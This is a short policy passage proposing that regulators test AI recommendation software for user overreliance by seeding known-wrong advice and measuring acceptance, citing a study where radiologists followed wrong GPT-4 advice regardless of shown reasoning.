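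Regulators could ask developers to test for overreliance directly by giving typical users some recommendations known to be wrong and reporting how often users accept them. Developers would also need to report how often users reject correct recommendations, since a system that everyone ignores would pass the first test. For software that depends on a reviewable explanation, the test should include a group that sees no explanation. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step as when it gave little or no reasoning.
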